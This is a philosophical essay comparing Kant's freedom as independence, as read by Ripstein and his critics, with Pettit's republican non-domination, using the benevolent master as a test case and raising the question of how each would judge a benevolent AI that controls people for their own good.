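# Kantian independence and republican non-domination: two accounts of freedom and their verdicts on benevolent AI control

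## Why a kind master is still a master

Independence and non-domination are two accounts of political freedom, or what makes a person free in relation to other people. Their defenders start from the same case. A good-natured master never interferes with his slave, who gets up when he likes, works at what he likes and keeps what he earns. But the master could start interfering tomorrow, for any reason or none, and no court would hear the slave's complaint.

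Independence is the idea of Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), the German philosopher, who held that each person has, simply by being human, a right not to be constrained by anyone else's choice, so far as everyone can have that right together. Arthur Ripstein, a philosopher and legal scholar at the University of Toronto, set out the reading of Kant's political philosophy that matters most here in *Force and Freedom* (2009). Non-domination is the idea of Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher at Princeton, who since the 1990s has revived an old republican line of thought on which people are free when no one has unchecked power to interfere in their choices. ("Republican" refers here to the Roman republic and its later admirers, and has nothing to do with the American party.)

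On both accounts, the slave of a kind master is unfree. This claim needs a theory, however obvious it may sound, because it is false on the account of freedom that many English-speaking philosophers have favoured for two centuries.

### Freedom as being left alone

The English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham took liberty to be the absence of coercion and concluded that every coercive law, even a good one, takes some liberty away. Most readers now meet this view in Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1959), where he describes a person as free to the degree that no one interferes with what they do. Berlin called this "negative" freedom and pictured it as an area within which a person can act unobstructed by others. If other people shrink that area below a certain minimum, he added, the person can be described as coerced, or even enslaved.

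Slavery, on this measure, means having little room to act. The kind master's slave has plenty, so to that extent he is free. He may well be freer than a citizen with many legal duties.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry "Republicanism" draws out what else people must accept if they think freedom is non-interference. They must say that the slaves of a kind master are freer than the slaves of a brutal one, though we might prefer to call them luckier. They must also say that a slave becomes freer as he learns to please his master, because the master then interferes with him less. The same reasoning applies to whole peoples. Suppose an empire gives the colonists it rules no political rights but rarely bothers to govern them. If the colonists revolt and win, and their new government passes more laws than the empire did, they have lost some of their freedom by gaining independence.

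These are appeals to intuition, and someone sufficiently attached to non-interference can resist them. He can grant that the flattering slave is in a degrading position but say that degradation is different from unfreedom. William Paley, an English clergyman and moral philosopher, took roughly this line about government in his *Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785). He counted people as free if every legal restraint on them did the public more good than harm. He recognized that, on this view, absolute rule would be no less free than the purest democracy if a despot could be expected to legislate with as much care for the people's welfare as a popular assembly would. Berlin granted something similar in his lecture, that a liberal-minded despot might leave his subjects a large measure of personal freedom.

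Paley thought people resist his admission because they mistake self-government, which protects liberty, for part of liberty itself. We want assemblies and less powerful masters, he thought, because despots and masters are unreliable. On this view, a slave with a kind master is already free and lacks only a guarantee that he will stay free. Several recent philosophers have made the same objection to Pettit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that non-domination is just secure non-interference under a more obscure name.

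Pettit answers that we can make interference unlikely in more than one way, and that it matters which we use. We could improve the master's character, as the old "mirror for princes" books tried to do by teaching rulers to be good, or we could take away his power. If insecurity were the only complaint, either would do, and we would have no objection to a master whose kindness was completely reliable. Republicans want his power reduced even then. This doesn't refute Paley, who could say that he is content with the good master, but it shows that the two positions disagree about a master who is reliably kind.

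Jonah Goldwater defends non-interference differently, arguing that someone is in fact interfering in the cases republicans describe as unfreedom without interference. This might hold for slavery as it actually existed. A law under which officers catch runaways closes off many options, however kind the master is, so a follower of Berlin need not call the slave free. That seems right, but it locates the unfreedom only in what the officers do or threaten to do. It leaves out the master's standing permission over everything else in the slave's day, which republicans and Kantians consider the problem.

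### Two reasons for the other verdict

On the non-domination account, the slave is unfree because the master can interfere at will, so the slave does everything with the master's permission. On the independence account, the slave is unfree because it is up to the master how the slave's body and the things he uses are used, so the slave has nothing of his own to use for purposes he has set himself.

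Neither reason depends on how the master behaves. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) traces this idea to the Roman contrast between the *liber*, or free person, and the *servus*, or slave, who was subject to a *dominus*, or master. The slave epitomised the loss of freedom, Pettit writes, "no matter how much latitude their master chose to give them." Frederick Douglass, who had been a slave in Maryland, wrote in 1855 that he had hated slavery, "not its mere incidents." The English radical Joseph Priestley applied the point to the American colonies in 1769, when their taxes were light. He argued that if the people of England could compel the colonists to pay one penny, they could use the same power to compel them to pay their last.

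The same problem arises in milder, present-day cases. Pettit describes an employer who has the power to fire a worker for speaking out for or against the government. At election time, the employer lets her say what she likes, and she speaks without being punished. On the republican view, she has latitude of speech but not freedom of speech, because whether she speaks still ultimately depends on the employer's will.

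### What "own master" means

Kantians and republicans both say that a slave isn't his own master. The phrase comes from Roman law, which divided persons into those who were *sui juris*, in their own right, and those under someone else's authority. Slaves belonged to the second class, but so did a Roman citizen's children, who stayed in it as adults until their father died or released them. A man of forty could command an army or serve as consul while everything he acquired legally belonged to his father. Even if he was rich in practice and got on very well with his father, he was not *sui juris*, because his status depended on whose authority he was under, regardless of how he was treated. Kant used the Latin term when he explained what a person's one natural right includes.

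In Kant's political philosophy and in Pettit's, being one's own master is a relation to other people. It differs from Berlin's "positive" freedom, which consists in mastering oneself. A gambler who wants to stop and can't lacks positive freedom even if he lives alone on an island, but he is fully free in Kant's and Pettit's sense because no one else is there to have authority over him. A weak-willed person who makes a mess of his life can be his own master in this sense, while a slave can't, however self-disciplined he is.

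Most of the argument about benevolent control depends on the distinction between a person's choices and a person's interests. Someone's interests are whatever makes their life go well, such as health, company, decent work and enough money. Other people can serve these interests without asking. Suppose the kind master moves his slave out of a district with fever, finds him a trade that suits him, and forbids a marriage that would have been miserable. If the master knows better than the slave on all three points, slavery has served the slave's interests very well.

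A kind master can look after his slave's welfare, but the slave's choices are still subject to the master. Choice, in Kant's sense (*Willkür*), is the capacity to set a purpose and take up means to it, which makes it different from a mere wish. I can wish to be in Rome while sitting still, but I choose to go there only if I do something about it, using means at my disposal, such as my legs or my money. If someone else controls my body and my tools, I can still wish for whatever I like, but he decides whether I may act on it. He can look after my health for me, but he can't make my choices for me. If a master picks the right trade for his slave, the slave may benefit, but the master has made the choice.

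Berlin, who disagreed with Kantians and republicans about the kind master, accepted that someone might coerce me for a good I am too blind to see, and that I might be better off for it. But he rejected the further claim that, because it is for my good, I have really willed it and nobody has coerced me. So defenders of all three ideas of freedom can agree that forcing people for their benefit is still forcing them. They disagree about benevolence that never needs to use force.

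A second distinction is between being able to do something to a person and being entitled to do it. A large neighbour can knock me down in the street, but he isn't entitled to, and I can take him to court if he does. A slave's master is able to beat him and also entitled to, because the law that would punish my neighbour protects the master. An entitlement can also outlast the ability. A master who falls ill on a remote farm, with no overseer or neighbours, keeps every legal right over his slaves but for the moment can't make them do anything.

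A kind master has both unchecked power over his slave and a legal right to it, so he is a poor test of any theory that rests on only one of them. Pettit objects to unchecked power, which he defines descriptively, without reference to whether it is wrongful. The independence account starts from the question of who is entitled to decide what. The two accounts reach the same verdict on slavery because slave law gave the master unchecked power by giving him a right to it. That agreement doesn't settle cases where someone has only the power or only the right. It is much less clear what to say about a large neighbour on a night when no police are about, who has only the power, or a bedridden master, who has only the right.

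This may be why people so often treat the two accounts as one. Niko Kolodny, a political philosopher who criticises the republican view, tends to group Kantians like Ripstein with republicans, as Pettit notes before setting the Kantian claims aside. Pettit himself goes further in a footnote to *On Rainer Forst's Kantian Republicanism*, where he describes Kant's freedom as independence as "in effect, republican freedom as non-domination."

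Both accounts reject kind mastery, so it should make no difference which one we apply to a new kind of master. Human masters were never very convincing examples of perfect kindness. Their moods change, they run into debt, and they die and leave their slaves to heirs, so Paley could always say that the real objection was the risk. An AI system that directs people's lives for their own good might be more dependable. A friendly superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human being and built to serve human interests, would be a kind master with most of the risk removed. Where do the two accounts disagree, and does the disagreement matter for an AI system that controls people for their own good?

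## The Kantian account: independence from another's choice

Kant set out his account of freedom in the Doctrine of Right, the first part of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). The Doctrine of Right is about what people may force one another to do, which Kant separates from whether they act from good motives. Two sentences near the beginning contain most of the account.

In stating the innate right, Kant defines freedom as "independence from being constrained by another's choice" (6:237, the volume and page in the standard German edition). He writes that this freedom, so far as it can coexist with everyone else's under a universal law, is "the only original right belonging to every man by virtue of ..."

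Since the constraint has to come from *another's* choice, nature can't take this freedom away. A landslide that blocks the road to my house may trap me for a week, but it doesn't put me under anyone's authority. The right protects *choice*, so it doesn't require others to grant my wishes or even meet my needs. If you refuse to lend me money, I can't act on my wish, but I still decide what to do with the money I have.

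The term *constrained* is harder to define. Wright (2022) points out in *Kantian Freedom as "Purposiveness"* that Kant never defines exactly what it is for one person's choice to constrain another wrongfully. Most of Ripstein's reconstruction is an attempt to fill that gap.

The *universal law* condition means that any limits must bind everyone in the same way. I can't have a right to open your letters unless you have a right to open mine. The right is *original* because nobody has to do anything to get it, whereas I own my house only because I did something, such as buying it. Kant uses *humanity* to mean a capacity, which Love (2025) describes in *The Right to Freedom* as the capacity to set ends for ourselves and pursue them at will. People who use this capacity badly still have it, so they have the right too.

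In the other sentence, at 6:230, Kant gives the universal principle of right. He calls an action right if it "can coexist with everyone's freedom in accordance with universal law," or if its maxim, the rule on which the person acts, leaves each person's freedom of choice consistent with everyone's freedom under such a law. Love connects this test for actions to the innate right, which belongs to persons, by reading the principle as a command to respect that right.

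### Purposes and means

In *Authority and Coercion*, which preceded *Force and Freedom*, Ripstein builds on Kant's distinction between choosing and wishing. He argues that choosing a purpose, unlike wishing for one, requires means, so people can set their own purposes only if they have means fully at their own disposal.

Other people can therefore wrong me through my means. In *Force and Freedom*, Ripstein reduces these wrongs to two kinds, injuring my powers and usurping them. If you break my fingers, I can't set myself any purpose that needs fingers, such as playing the piano. If you usurp my powers, you use what is mine for a purpose I haven't agreed to. Ripstein thinks usurpation is the more basic wrong, and his example, which Wright recounts, is a dentist who secretly puts fluoride on the teeth of a man who campaigns against fluoride. The man's teeth may well be better for it, but the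 dentist has still usurped his powers by deciding what to do with them.

Contracts add to a person's means. If you promise under contract to repair my roof, I can count on your work when I make plans, and you wrong me by staying at home. Without the contract I have no complaint against you, even if the roof leaks badly. Kant also recognises a relation in which one person has to act for another's ends without having promised to, as parents do for children. He treats this as a special status with its own rules, and he doesn't think a government has this relation to its adult citizens.

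Ripstein often describes usurpation as the wrongdoer choosing for the victim, and Wright doubts that this is correct. Suppose you point a pistol at me and tell me to dance. I dance, but my purpose is to stay alive. Kant says that others can force me to perform actions but can never force me to have an end. So, Wright argues, you haven't chosen my purpose, and the wrong must be that you wrongfully restricted my options.

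Ripstein has part of an answer, because he also describes usurpation as using someone's means. On that description, you are using my legs for your amusement, whatever my own reason for moving them. But this doesn't explain why the threat is wrongful when a shopkeeper's "pay or go without milk" isn't, since both restrict my options and get me to do what someone else wants. The difference seems to be that the milk is the shopkeeper's to withhold, while my life isn't yours to take. If so, we have to know what belongs to whom before we can say who has usurped whose powers. Valentini's objection, discussed below, starts from this point.

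### What the account leaves out

Kant's account is formal in the sense that right takes no account of the "matter" of choice, which is the end each person has in mind (6:230). When a merchant buys goods from me, what matters is whether we both dealt freely, not whether he will profit from them. Zanitelli (2022), in *Freedom as Non-Domination and Private Law's Autonomy*, shows how far this goes in Ripstein's treatment of private law, which covers property, contracts and injuries between individuals. The law may limit my driving so that I don't run people over, but it may not make me drive a stranger to hospital, because his purpose, though much more important than mine, gives him no claim on my car.

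Ripstein separates the choices that wrong people from the many that merely get in their way by distinguishing a person's purposes from their purposiveness, or capacity to decide what to use their means for. If you buy the last quart of milk in the shop, you frustrate my purpose of having milk in my coffee. But my money is still mine to spend on something else, so you have only changed the world in which I spend it. He says the same about someone who stands where I had hoped to stand, or who spends the evening with the person I had hoped to see.

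Freedom on this account is relational. It concerns how people stand towards one another, so we can't measure it by counting options. Ripstein contrasts his view with one strand in the tradition of John Stuart Mill, on which anything that makes an action prohibitively expensive also makes people less free. On the Kantian view, a rise in the price of flights doesn't make me less free, even if I can no longer afford to fly. Love makes a similar point about a patient who has only one promising treatment available. The patient still makes an important free choice about whether to have it.

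The account also holds that harm to a person's interests is neither necessary nor sufficient for a wrong, and Ripstein gives a case for each half.

Ripstein (2006), in *Beyond the Harm Principle*, argues that an act can wrong someone without harming them. He imagines letting himself into your house and taking a nap in your bed. He breaks nothing, lays his own sheets over yours and leaves before you get home. You are no worse off, and if you never find out, you won't be upset. Most people would still say he should not have been there. Ripstein's explanation is that the bed is yours, so it is up to you what anyone uses it for, and he made that decision without you.

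Ripstein aims the case at Mill's harm principle, on which society may restrain people only to prevent harm to others. A follower of Mill can reply that we forbid all uninvited naps because many intruders do damage. That may well justify the law, but it makes the harmless nap wrong only as a breach of a useful rule, whereas you resent the intruder's being in your bed. The follower of Mill could instead count your loss of control over your bedroom as a harm in itself. But Ripstein claims only that the harm principle fails when we read it narrowly, so someone who widens it in this way has conceded his point.

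In the other case, from *Force and Freedom*, one neighbour has a dilapidated garage near the boundary, and the other grows porcini mushrooms in its shade. When the owner takes the garage down, the light kills the mushrooms. His act has harmed her, but Ripstein says he hasn't wronged her. She has a right to her mushrooms, so he would wrong her if he carelessly spilled fungicide on them, but she has no right to have them stay in a particular condition, or to have him keep supplying the shade they need.

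This is because, if she won, she could make him keep up a garage he doesn't want, on his own land, for the sake of her mushrooms. His land would then serve her purpose without his agreement, which is what was wrong with the nap. It doesn't matter whether he wants the space for a clinic or hates the look of the garage. Her case would be different if she had paid him to leave it standing, because the shade would then be a means he had given her a right to use.

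Some readers find this indifference repellent. In *Ripstein, Kant and barbarism*, a blog post on *Force and Freedom*, Bertram (2010) calls the book excellent but reports "a revulsion at the implications of such a system." He prefers philosophers who pay at least some attention to welfare, and adds in the comments that a Kantian state could be perfectly just yet extremely unequal.

Ripstein argues that a state has to relieve destitution as a matter of right, because of the dependence it creates rather than because starving is bad for people. In a world where others own everything, someone with nothing can't use his own body, or even occupy space, without another person's permission. He depends on other people for every purpose he might have, whereas the mushroom grower depends on her neighbour for only one. That complete dependence puts him in the legal position of a slave or a serf.

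Bertram thinks a Victorian workhouse would meet this requirement. That is an odd example, since the inmates lived under the orders of an official whose title was, in fact, Master. But his point survives if we replace the workhouse with a very small weekly payment. A person could live on it at nobody's mercy and still live badly, and Ripstein's argument gives them no claim to more. (Jon Mandle, another political philosopher, answers Bertram that the very unequal state might be legitimate without being as just as a more equal one.)

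Zanitelli finds a different problem in Ripstein's argument about poverty. He distinguishes legal freedom, which is control over whatever is one's own, from factual freedom, which is not having to depend on others in practice. A destitute man already has legal freedom, since he controls the little he owns, so Ripstein must be relying on factual freedom. Zanitelli concludes that this makes private law a tool for preventing dependence, although Ripstein wanted it to serve no outside goal.

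A Kantian might reply that the two can't be separated so neatly. The poor man's body is his, but he doesn't control even that if there is nowhere he may stand without permission. I think this reply works for him, but it works less well for someone who has no food but can sleep in a public park, because hunger limits his use of his body and the need for permission doesn't. Ripstein would have to say that this person is at others' mercy because they own all the food.

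### How everyone can be free at once

On the non-interference view, one person's freedom conflicts with another's. A law against assault protects the victim's freedom by taking away some of the attacker's, and legislators have to decide whose freedom matters more. Hillel Steiner, a political philosopher who takes this view, describes the pursuit of more personal liberty as a zero-sum game.

On the Kantian view, a law against assault takes no freedom from the attacker. Love reads the innate right as a right to direct one's own will and nobody else's, so my right to use my fists never included a right to use them on your face. I can have full control over my body while you have full control over yours, and neither of us has to give any up if a hundred more people join us.

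This is why Kantians say a state should secure freedom, not maximise it. Once everyone has independence, there is no more of it to produce. Freedom of speech works the same way. As Love explains it, I may say what I like to others as long as that doesn't diminish what is theirs. A ban on threatening people with injury therefore needn't balance speech against safety, because the right to speak doesn't cover such threats. Legislators do make trade-offs, but between interests. When a town puts up streetlamps, it weighs safer streets against darker skies and then gives people rights that reflect the decision.

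Ripstein offers this account as an answer to an objection that he traces to the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge and that the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart later restated. The objection is that liberty doesn't limit itself. When two liberties conflict, we can't choose between them by appealing to liberty alone, so we need some other value to decide. Ripstein replies that independence does limit itself, because nobody's independence includes control over anyone else.

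His own wording doesn't always fit the reply. In "Authority and Coercion" he writes that if we look at norms as reciprocal limits on what private people may do to one another, "any increase in my freedom thereby decreases yours." That sounds like Steiner's zero-sum game. He may mean only that I can't get more than an equal share except at your expense, which is consistent with everyone having a full and equal share. Even so, he is treating freedom as something that comes in amounts when he talks about increases and decreases.

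How your freedom fits with mine also depends on where the boundaries between us lie. These are fairly easy to set for bodies, since each of us has one and they don't overlap, but hard for almost everything else, such as how carefully I have to drive. Zanitelli notes that Ripstein doesn't claim to derive one correct standard of care. Ripstein's principle excludes certain reasons for choosing a standard, such as making society richer, and leaves courts to find limits that reconcile the freedom of drivers with that of pedestrians. Several standards might do that. Kant thinks people need public law to settle such questions for everyone.

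### Does independence presuppose the rights it is meant to explain?

Laura Valentini, a political philosopher then at University College London, thinks this exposes a flaw in the whole project. In *Kant, Ripstein, and the Circle of Freedom*, she argues that Ripstein's account is circular. Ripstein says that the right to freedom grounds all our other rights. He defines it as the right to be one's own master, which means being able to use one's own means for one's own purposes without hindrance from others. But a person's own means are the means they have a right to, so the right to freedom turns out to be a right to use whatever one has a right to use. That definition is uninformative unless we already know what rights people have, in which case we don't need it.

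Valentini applies this to Ripstein's example of two shops. Sam opens a shop next door to John's, sells similar things for less and takes his customers. Ripstein says John is still his own master. Valentini replies that this assumes people are entitled to whatever they gain by trading freely, which is a controversial claim about justice. John Rawls, for example, thought a just society had to correct the results of free exchange when they became too unequal. On his view, what Sam may keep depends on much more than whether he forced anyone to shop with him. Valentini argues that we can't use the idea of independence to settle this disagreement, because we have to settle it before we can say whether anyone has interfered with John's independence.

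Wright reaches a similar conclusion from the quart of milk example. Ripstein says the other shopper affected my purpose but not my capacity to choose. But he also says that I can choose something only if I take it to be within my power, and can otherwise only wish for it. Once the last milk is gone and I have no way to get more, I can no longer choose to have milk in my coffee. So the other shopper seems to have reduced my capacity to choose. To deny that, we have to say that I was never entitled to have milk available to me.

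Valentini also objects that this idea of freedom has strange implications. If only violations of rights can make people unfree, then a justly imprisoned burglar has lost no freedom, and neither has someone who pays a just tax. She adds that Ripstein uses "freedom" in a second sense. He defines coercion as a limitation of freedom, and he says that rescuers who use force to free a kidnapper's victim coerce the kidnapper. But the rescuers don't limit any freedom the kidnapper had a right to, so "freedom" here must mean using the means one happens to have for the purposes one happens to have. People can't all have a right to that, because their purposes conflict.

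Her remedy is to ask what freedom is before asking how much of it each person should have. We could then say that the burglar has lost freedom and deserved to. But Kantians would have to give up the claim that everything follows from one right, and they would need a way to measure freedom. They would have to decide, for example, whether a person with ten trivial options has more freedom than a person with two important ones. Ripstein wanted to avoid questions of this kind.

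Ripstein (2012), in *Form and Matter in Kantian Political Philosophy*, replies that the circle is only apparent and comes from misunderstanding what a Kantian right is. He accepts that such rights are partly indeterminate but denies that this is a problem.

The reply looks strongest where the means in question is a person's body, because the argument there isn't circular. We don't need a theory of property to know whose teeth the dentist treated. If each person has the innate right, they have it first over their own body, and the kind master's slave is unfree for that reason alone.

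Land is different because an owner's rights over it depend on local law. In Scotland the public may walk across most open country, whoever owns it, while in England people may walk freely over much less of it. Both rules apply equally to everyone, so both seem consistent with Kant's universal law. A walker who crosses a hillside without asking may therefore wrong the owner in England but not in Scotland. Ripstein's account can explain why it matters that she crossed a boundary, but only once the law has set one. The mushroom case also depends on the law, because it assumes that the owner of a garage is free to demolish it, which a conservation law could forbid.

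So Valentini seems right that independence alone doesn't settle what people own. This counts against the claim that every other right can be deduced from a single right. It counts less against the weaker claim that the innate right limits which systems of property are acceptable and leaves their details to legislation. For instance, no acceptable system could make one person the property of another, however well it suited everyone's interests.

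### An openly moral conception

Love accepts that the Kantian idea of freedom is thoroughly moral and thinks this is an advantage. She argues that people who understand freedom as non-interference face a dilemma. If they count any obstacle to doing what one wants as a loss of freedom, they can describe freedom without making moral judgements, but they wrongly count a kind master's slave as free. If they count only some obstacles, such as those for which someone is morally responsible, their verdicts seem more plausible, but they have used a moral theory to define freedom and so can't use freedom as a foundation for that theory.

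Love argues that the Kantian conception avoids this problem because it is "moral" but not "moralized." A moralized definition starts from interference in general and uses a separate list of rights to narrow it. Kantians instead start from the claim that each person has an innate right to direct their own will, consistently with everyone else's doing the same, and by "free" they mean that others respect this right. She thinks this isn't circular, because the innate right doesn't presuppose the further rights that Kantians base on it.

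This deals with the definition, because if the innate right comes first, defining freedom and right together is not a problem. But it doesn't make the right any more informative about land or shops, and Love doesn't claim that it does. She says our rights over external things are indeterminate until we settle them through a state, which in her view has to be democratic. In John and Sam's case, she could say that a legislature may permit price competition or regulate it, as long as it respects everyone's innate right. That is a reasonable answer, but Valentini could accept most of it, since she was asking for an account of what belongs to John that doesn't come from the idea of freedom alone.

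Love has a better answer about the burglar. She offers the Kantian conception as an account only of the freedom that people have a right to, which is one kind of freedom among others. So she can say that the locked door makes the burglar unfree in the ordinary sense, but that the state hasn't violated his right to freedom. But she gives up a neutral measure of freedom. Two people who disagree about what rights everyone has can't use this conception to find out which of two countries is freer, and someone who rejects its moral starting point has no reason to use it.

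Love classes both the Kantian account and Pettit's as republican because they agree about the kind master. But Pettit's definition of freedom, like the non-interference one, is meant to be free of moral judgements. Love suggests in a footnote that he may face the same dilemma as defenders of non-interference, though she says that arguing for this is beyond her paper. Some critics have said that he relies on moral assumptions when he denies that parents dominate their children or that prisons dominate their inmates. Others say that if he drops those assumptions, his definition no longer guides action.

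She is more definite about the verdicts. Murder and assault violate the right to freedom, she says, and "domination" doesn't naturally describe either. A stranger who punches me in the street and runs off has wronged me even if he has no standing power over me and the police catch him within the hour. Conversely, one person can have power over another without violating anyone's right to freedom, even if the other person doesn't control that power.

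Love gives no example of such power, but the garage case is one. The owner can destroy his neighbour's crop by taking down the garage whenever he likes, for any reason, and she cannot stop him. On the Kantian account she is as independent as he is, because the garage is his. Whether he dominates her in Pettit's sense depends on whether taking down one's own garage can count as interfering in someone else's choices.

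## Pettit's account: freedom as the absence of arbitrary power

Pettit defines freedom in stages, starting with a single choice and ending with a free person. On his account, whether the garage owner makes his neighbour unfree depends on this definition.

Kant's "choice" is a capacity, but Pettit uses the word for a particular decision and its options. He says the options exclude one another, cover every possibility, and are up to the person choosing. A voter who can back the government, back the opposition or stay at home has a choice with three options. Writing to a newspaper by post and writing by email would normally count as one option, because hardly anyone cares which they use.

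If a flood has washed away the road to a town, going there isn't up to me. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, says that someone whom nature keeps from an option isn't a candidate for freedom in that choice, because we can ask whether another person controls my choice only if I could otherwise make it. Pettit (2002), in *Keeping Republican Freedom Simple*, describes poverty and ill health as "conditioning" freedom without "compromising" it. They leave people with fewer choices in which to be free, and he wants the state to address this, but they don't put anyone under a master.

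### Interfering in a choice

Another agent interferes in a choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Suppose I want to go on a march. The police can remove that option by closing a bridge on the route. They can replace it by fining everyone who turns up, so that I can no longer march and keep my money, only march and pay. They can misrepresent it by falsely announcing that the organisers have called the march off. Pettit counts manipulation as interference along with lying, because both can distort how an option looks to the person choosing.

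Unlike a penalty, a reward I can refuse doesn't reduce my freedom. If someone offers me money to stay at home, I can still march, or stay at home without taking the money, so he has only added an option. But Pettit notes that an offer I can't refuse would reduce my freedom just as a penalty does, even if I welcomed it. Likewise, a relative who rebuilds my kitchen while I am away has interfered in my choice of kitchen, even if I am delighted with the result.

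The interferer must know what he is doing, but he needn't be doing anything wrong. Pettit counts a policeman who stops a murder as interfering with the murderer, because he wants to describe interference before arguing about when it is justified.

It also doesn't matter whether I wanted the option. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, thought that an obstacle makes a man unfree only if it stops him from doing what he has a will to do. Berlin objected that, on this kind of view, a prisoner could free himself by learning to enjoy prison. Pettit finds the objection devastating, and he adopts Berlin's picture of a free choice as a set of doors that must all be open, including those the person never tries.

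By these definitions, the garage owner probably can interfere with his neighbour. She has a choice between growing mushrooms in that spot and growing something else, and he can knowingly remove one of those options. His owning the garage makes no difference at this stage because the definition of interference doesn't mention ownership, whereas Ripstein would start by asking who owns what.

### Power at will

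Pettit adds a doorkeeper to Berlin's picture. Even if all the doors are open, I get through only because the doorkeeper lets me, since he can shut any of them when he likes. Pettit calls this "standby" control over my choice, as opposed to the active control the doorkeeper would have if he started shutting doors. Domination is exposure to this kind of power, which its holder can use more or less at will.

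The employer who could fire a worker for her politics is a doorkeeper. The worker can speak for the government, speak against it or say nothing. If her employer threatened to fire critics, he would replace the option of criticising the government with the option of criticising it and losing her job. In Pettit's example he makes no such threat, so all three options are open, and a follower of Berlin would find nothing wrong with the choice. Pettit objects that they are open only because her employer is willing to leave them open.

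She would still rely on his goodwill if he were a convinced liberal, or even if he wished he didn't have the power. The same would be true if she loved the government and had no wish to criticise it, because he could still take away the option. She could speak without relying on his goodwill if the law let her challenge a political dismissal in court, or if her colleagues could answer one with a strike that he couldn't withstand.

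On Pettit's view, an employer dominates a worker only if he knows about his power over her. If he could legally fire her but wrongly believes the law forbids it, he has the material means to interfere but not yet the power to. He begins to dominate her when a lawyer corrects him, though nothing in her contract has changed. The same rule applies to groups. When someone walks into a café full of hostile racists, the customers dominate that person as a group only if each knows that the others would back him up if he started the taunting.

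The worker can be dominated without knowing it. If she finds out years later that her employer could have fired her, she learns that she was less free than she had thought. Requiring the employer to know about his power is awkward, though, because his ignorance then protects her from domination, and ignorance is no more reliable than kindness. Pettit accepts that people in the employer's position tend to find out, but says this shows only that domination is likely to come about, not that it already exists.

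Domination also comes in degrees. An employer who risks only some grumbling if he interferes dominates a worker more than one who risks a lawsuit, and an employer who can dismiss her dominates her more than one who can only move her desk. Domination also varies with how long the power lasts. A mugger has power over his victim for a minute, whereas under many old marriage laws a husband had it over his wife for life. Pettit adds that an agent's ability to interfere may vary with how psychologically congenial they find it. This is surprising, because a tender-hearted master finds whipping very uncongenial, and if that makes him less able to whip, his kindness makes his slave less dominated. Pettit presumably means that some people can't bring themselves to interfere, which is different from not wanting to, but the two are hard to tell apart in a very kind master.

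Pettit thinks the mugger dominates his victim, because even a brief power is a power. Love, by contrast, found "domination" an unnatural word for an assault by a stranger. Pettit uses domination to explain why we would rather lose something by accident than to a criminal. Losing my wallet down a drain leaves me as poor as having it stolen, but the thief has also exercised power over me.

### Three versions of "arbitrary"

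Republicans traditionally call the doorkeeper's power "arbitrary", from the Latin *arbitrium*, a person's will or decision. But everyone's power has some limits, so Pettit has had to say which limits stop a power from being arbitrary, and he has put this in three ways over almost thirty years.

In *Republicanism* (1997), power was arbitrary unless something forced the person who held it to respect the interests of the people under it. Pettit (2006), in *The Determinacy of Republican Policy*, quotes his own wording that the interferer must track "what the interests of those others require according to their own judgments." A kind master may follow his slave's interests, but his power is still arbitrary because he does so only because he wants to. Pettit also means the interests people are ready to avow, not the ones they ought to avow. If a company had to treat its workers as a panel of doctors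 thought best, whatever the workers said, its power over them would still be arbitrary.

In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit asks instead whether the people subject to a power control it. He had come to prefer "uncontrolled" to "arbitrary" because he worried that "arbitrary" sounds like a moral criticism and suggests breaking rules, although a master could follow strict rules that go against his slaves' interests. He may not have thought of this as a large change. In 2006 he was already describing forced tracking as a kind of control. He compared it to the position of Ulysses' sailors, who tie him to the mast on his own orders and keep him there while he begs them to let him go.

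The two tests give different answers when someone other than the affected person constrains the power-holder. Suppose a trustee manages a woman's inheritance. A court makes him follow what she says her interests are and would remove him if he didn't, but she can't give him orders, overrule him or replace him. His power over her isn't arbitrary on the 1997 version, but it is on the 2012 version, because the court controls him and she doesn't.

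In a note to his 2026 paper, Pettit says that "arbitrary" has the descriptive meaning of "unchecked", or something similar. He adds that writers use various terms, so this is probably a gloss and not a new theory. But taken at face value, it is a weaker test than either of the others, because it doesn't specify who does the checking or for whose benefit. It is close to the view of Frank Lovett, a republican political theorist who has written with Pettit, that power is arbitrary when it is unconstrained.

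Suppose an imperial government ignores what its colonists want and makes a colonial tax collector follow a detailed rulebook. His superiors check everything he does, so he has no unchecked power. But nothing makes him track the colonists' interests, and they don't control him.

| Is the power arbitrary? | If it means "not forced to track avowed interests" (1997) | If it means "not controlled by those subject to it" (2012) | If it means "unchecked" (2026) |
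|---|---|---|---|
| A kind master over his slave | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A trustee whom a court holds to the beneficiary's stated interests | No | Yes | No |
| A tax collector bound by a rulebook that ignores the colonists | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ulysses' sailors, following his orders | No | No | No |

If "arbitrary" means "unchecked", the fewest powers count as arbitrary, because control and forced tracking are themselves checks. Pettit could still say the colonists are unfree, because the imperial parliament can change the rules whenever it likes. It therefore dominates the colonists even if the tax collector doesn't.

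It is harder to find a power that is arbitrary on the 1997 version but not on the 2012 one. One possible example is a man who pays a trainer to lock him out of his kitchen, to keep him on a diet he admits is bad for him, and who can end the arrangement at any time by saying so. He controls the trainer, but nothing makes the trainer serve his interests. Even then, Pettit could say that by giving the order the man has shown what he thinks his interests are.

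The trustee case matters for benevolence because, on the 1997 version, a benevolent controller doesn't dominate people so long as something compels the benevolence and those people define what counts as their good. *What is arbitrary power?* (2017) defends that version against both the control test and Lovett's view, concluding that Pettit "got it right the first time." The 1997 version is attractive for people who can say what matters to them but can't supervise anybody, such as some patients with dementia, because if freedom required them to control their carers, even the best carer would dominate them.

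For a competent adult, the control version looks better. The court that holds the trustee to her interests is also a doorkeeper, one step removed. If the court stops protecting her interests, she can do nothing unless she shares, as a citizen, in control of the courts. Someone who thinks a slave is unfree because he depends on his master's goodwill should be uneasy about her dependence on the court's goodwill.

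In every version of his account, Pettit insists that arbitrariness is a matter of fact. The philosopher Christopher McMahon read him as saying that interference is arbitrary when it is not morally permitted. Pettit replied that whether the right controls constrain someone's interference is a factual question, so people with different values can agree that domination exists and argue only about how bad it is. The 2026 paper separates an arbitrary *power of interference* from a power of *arbitrary interference*. The second phrase suggests a power to do something unjustified. A kind master might never do anything unjustified, but his power to interfere is still arbitrary because nothing checks it.

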